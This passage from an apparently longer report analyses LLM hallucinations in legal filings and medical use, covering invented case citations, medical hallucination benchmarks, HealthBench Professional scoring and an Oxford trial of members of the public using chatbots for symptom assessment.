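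The check relies on the task's own files, so it is well suited to finding a misreported contract. It probably catches fewer false statements about court decisions, because the files may not include those decisions.

### Invented cases in court filings

False statements about case law by chatbots have reached the courts. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research because their legal research subscription gave them only limited access to federal cases. They cited at least six decisions that didn't exist, including one called *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and filed purported copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up.

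On June 22, 2023, three months after OpenAI announced GPT-4's bar exam result, Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He punished them partly for defending the fake cases instead of correcting the record.

The French lawyer Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists rulings in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It listed 206 cases in July 2025, according to an NPR report carried by MPR News (2025), and 1,455 by May 17, 2026. The legal technology vendor Vaquill took the latest count from the database's October 10 update, which listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States. The database therefore grew by about four cases a day up to May and five a day after that.

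It would be a mistake to conclude that newer models invent more cases. A hallucination rate for court filings would be

filings with invented citations / all filings written with a model's help

and nobody knows the denominator. Suppose that people come to use models for ten times as many filings, while the share with an invented case falls by half. The number of bad filings then rises fivefold, although the models have become more reliable.

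Detection has changed as well. After so many published rulings, judges and opposing lawyers have good reason to look up an unfamiliar case, and Charlotin now offers an automatic reference checker. *Benchmarking Legal Hallucination Detection* measures how well such tools work. The best system it tested reliably found nonexistent cases and mismatched names but struggled with misquotations and real cases that a brief misrepresents. HalluHard showed that these are the errors that remain when a model can search. The number of cases in the database could therefore fall while lawyers keep filing briefs with false claims about real decisions.

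Many rulings also don't identify the model. Of five entries from April to June 2023, two name ChatGPT, which could mean GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and three name no tool. The date of a ruling doesn't help much either, because the filing may be months older. We therefore can't use the database to compare reasoning models with others.

The true number of bad filings is almost certainly higher than the count. Charlotin leaves out mere allegations and told NPR that there are probably many more cases. Every entry involves a person who didn't check the citations, and in three of those five early entries that person had no lawyer. In AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), Charlotin observes that some lawyers who cite invented cases lose their credibility but still win because they were right on the merits.

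### Invented and unsupported clinical statements

Medical studies use broader definitions of hallucination than legal studies do. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) count any misleading medical content that a model generates as hallucination. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* lists seven categories of hallucination, including unsafe recommendations and failure to follow instructions. A model could give dangerous advice without inventing anything, so a high hallucination rate in a medical study may not mean that the model made up facts.

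Kim and colleagues ran several models on Med-HALT, a medical hallucination test. In some tasks, the model has to notice that none of the answer options is right, that a suggested answer is wrong or that the question is nonsense. In others, it has to recall the title or web address of a research article. A reasoning model, the thinking version of Gemini 2.0 with search, did best. Two other reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-preview, also did better than earlier models. Asking models to think step by step helped quite consistently. Models with special medical training, such as PMC-LLaMA and MedAlpaca, hallucinated about 60% of the time.

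This seems to support the popular inference that better reasoners hallucinate less, but the scoring makes it weaker. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 0.25. The formula has no separate term for abstentions, so with an accuracy of C the average score is

C − 0.25 × (1 − C) = 1.25C − 0.25

The score depends only on accuracy. At 60% accuracy, for example, it is 0.5. Kim and colleagues' "hallucination resistance" therefore largely measures how often a model answers correctly. The tasks with nonsense questions are still relevant, because a model can pass them only by rejecting a false premise.

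Later results from Kim et al. support the same conclusion. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) reports that general-purpose models gave hallucination-free answers 76.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for specialised medical models. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* reports that Kim et al. also traced more than 64% of the hallucinations to faulty reasoning rather than missing knowledge, but warns that this figure comes from one dataset. If the figure holds more widely, better reasoning should prevent many clinical errors, though it can't supply a fact or reference that the model lacks.

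References are exactly where some newer models did badly. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models in Neurocritical Care* examines 300 citations on the intensive care of brain injuries and related conditions. The study gave each citation a score from 0 for no hallucination to 3 for a complete fabrication:

| Model | Any hallucination (%) | Serious inaccuracy, score 2 or 3 (%) | Complete fabrication (%) |
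|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 10 | 8 |
| GPT-5.3 | 69 | 44 | 27 |
| Grok 4 | 73 | 66 | 50 |

DeepSeek-V3, an older non-reasoning model, did much better than the two newer ones. Reasoning may not be the cause, because the models come from three companies and differ in many other ways. Differences in search access could matter more than anything else. The errors also cluster by topic. Grok 4 had no hallucinated citations on raised pressure inside the skull, but all its citations on monitoring brain-injured patients were faulty. With ten citations per topic, a few bad responses could account for much of the difference between models.

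Reasoning made little difference to diagnosis in the models of 2024 and 2025. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* covers 47 diagnostic cases. The two best systems, both reasoning models, were right in 30 of them, but the advantage of reasoning models over others was slight and not statistically significant. *Evaluating the Performance of DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 Versus OpenAI Models* reports that o1 pro, o3-mini and GPT-4o all scored between 75% and 76% on the Chinese medical licensing exam. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) cites earlier work in which thinking step by step did not consistently help with medical questions, unlike in Kim and colleagues' tests.

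A wrong diagnosis is often not a hallucination in the ordinary sense. In *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios*, Gemini 3 Pro answered 90.7% of questions correctly when it could choose from a list and 88.9% without one. DeepSeek-R1 answered 86.4% and 80.9% correctly, and its longer chains of thought did not improve its accuracy. Most of Gemini's errors were answers that a doctor could reasonably have considered. They would be marked wrong in an exam and might harm a patient, but the model hadn't made up a symptom or a study.

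### HealthBench

OpenAI built HealthBench to measure something closer to medical practice. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped write 5,000 realistic health conversations and the criteria for grading them. The criteria cover accuracy, communication, completeness, understanding of context and instruction-following, so accuracy is only one part of the score.

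HealthBench Professional, a later and harder version of HealthBench, has 525 cases, in each of which the model writes the next reply in a conversation with a clinician (*InclusionMed*, 2026). OpenAI selected the cases from 15,079 conversations, some of them deliberately adversarial (*MDIA*, 2026). *MDIA* also cautions that such scores are technical evidence and can't replace clinical trials, and that a company that sells models has a conflict of interest when it also provides the benchmark.

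Longer answers have more chances to satisfy the criteria, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which lowered its score by 3.5 points, from 68.2 to 64.7. (The launch page gives 63.4, a score from before OpenAI corrected a faulty test setup.) GPT-5.5 scored 51.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol 60.5, so the newer models clearly do better.

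Across companies, these scores bear little relation to GPQA Diamond. The table uses the corrected figure for GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's launch results for the rest:

| Model | GPQA Diamond (%) | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0 | 64.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.3 | 52.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6 | 60.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7 | 58.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7 | 56.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6 | 60.9 |

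Gemini 3.8 Flash ranks second on the science exam and last on HealthBench Professional, and Claude Fable 5's ranks are the reverse. The rank correlation between the two tests is close to zero, partly because the exam barely separates these models, with only about seven questions between the best and worst. OpenAI also ran the Claude models itself and graded them with GPT-5.4.

A higher HealthBench score doesn't necessarily mean fewer false statements either. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* lists safety and telling people when to seek care among the qualities its tests assess. If a clinician asks about a drug dose, a reply that gives the right dose but doesn't ask about the patient's kidneys may lose points without containing anything false. Another reply may gain points for good questions and clear advice even though it cites an invented trial. The total score therefore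 doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra's 4.2-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol comes from better facts, better judgment or both.

### The Oxford trial

HealthBench has no real users, whose behavior can matter more than the model's medical knowledge. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this with 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios as if the events had happened at home. They then named the conditions that might be responsible and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

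The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group, who could use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. They collected 600 responses from each group.

When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well as these users at choosing an action but significantly better at naming relevant conditions, with 1.76 times the odds.

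Bean and colleagues searched the conversations to find where the drop from 94.9% occurred. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, so over 20 points were lost before users chose an answer. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 users left important information out of their first message, and only seven of them added symptoms later. The rest of the drop, more than 30 points, occurred when users left a relevant condition out of their answer even though the model had mentioned it.

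The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were on the doctors' list. The users' final choices were barely better, at 38.7%, so the users evidently found it hard to tell good suggestions from bad ones. One user explained a decision by saying the AI had "seemed pretty confident".

Most of this is a failure of communication, not hallucination. If a user mentions a headache but not its sudden onset, a model can give an answer that is reasonable given that information but wrong for the patient. But the models also made their own mistakes. One told a user to call an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, recommended the Australian emergency number. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark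 room. The phone number comes closest to a hallucination. The advice to lie down was more dangerous, but it was an error of judgment.

Scores on exam questions about the same conditions did not predict these problems. The researchers picked 236 relevant licensing-style questions from MedQA. In several cases a model scored above 80% on them while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded with the matching scenario. Tests in which a language model played the patient weren't much better at predicting the problems. The simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their results were only weakly related to how the real participants did.

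All three models are old, and none is a reasoning model. A newer model may well ask better questions and draw out the missing symptoms, so the trial can't show how users would do with a current one. It does show that a model's high score on medical questions doesn't guarantee that its users will do well.

### Invented facts and other causes

Invented facts explain the fake court cases, the fabricated medical citations and some of the failures in LAB. Their share of the LAB failures depends on the model. Astra for Law 6.2 fails 79% of tasks, but it produces only 0.03 material hallucinations per task, so they can explain failure on at most about 3% of tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort produces 0.75 per task. If these were spread at random, about half of all tasks would contain at least one, and the model would complete only about half of the tasks even if it met every criterion.

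The rest of Astra for Law's failures come mostly from the length of the tasks. It meets 94.4% of the criteria, which would be an excellent result on an exam that gives credit for every right answer, but a client may lose money because of one missed clause. If it had a 94.4% chance of meeting each of the 57 criteria in the takeover example, independently of the others, it would meet them all only 4% of the time (0.944⁵⁷). Its real completion rate is higher, presumably because its misses cluster in certain tasks and some tasks have fewer criteria.

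Missing context can lead a model to invent things, and supplying it can help a great deal. *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery* tests whether GPT-5 can assign the official procedure codes to reports of brain tumor operations. The basic version of the system produced 105 hallucinated codes, some that didn't exist and others that existed but meant something else. Three versions with added context produced eight, six and two. The gain was smaller for medical images. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, which tested models that are now old, reports that clinical information about the patient reduced the number of readings with invented findings from 1,026 to 849 out of 1,260.

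In the Oxford trial, performance dropped mainly because users left out information and because of how they used the model's answers. Fewer hallucinations would have spared one participant the incomplete phone number, but the others would still have had to report the right symptoms and pick the right condition from the model's suggestions.
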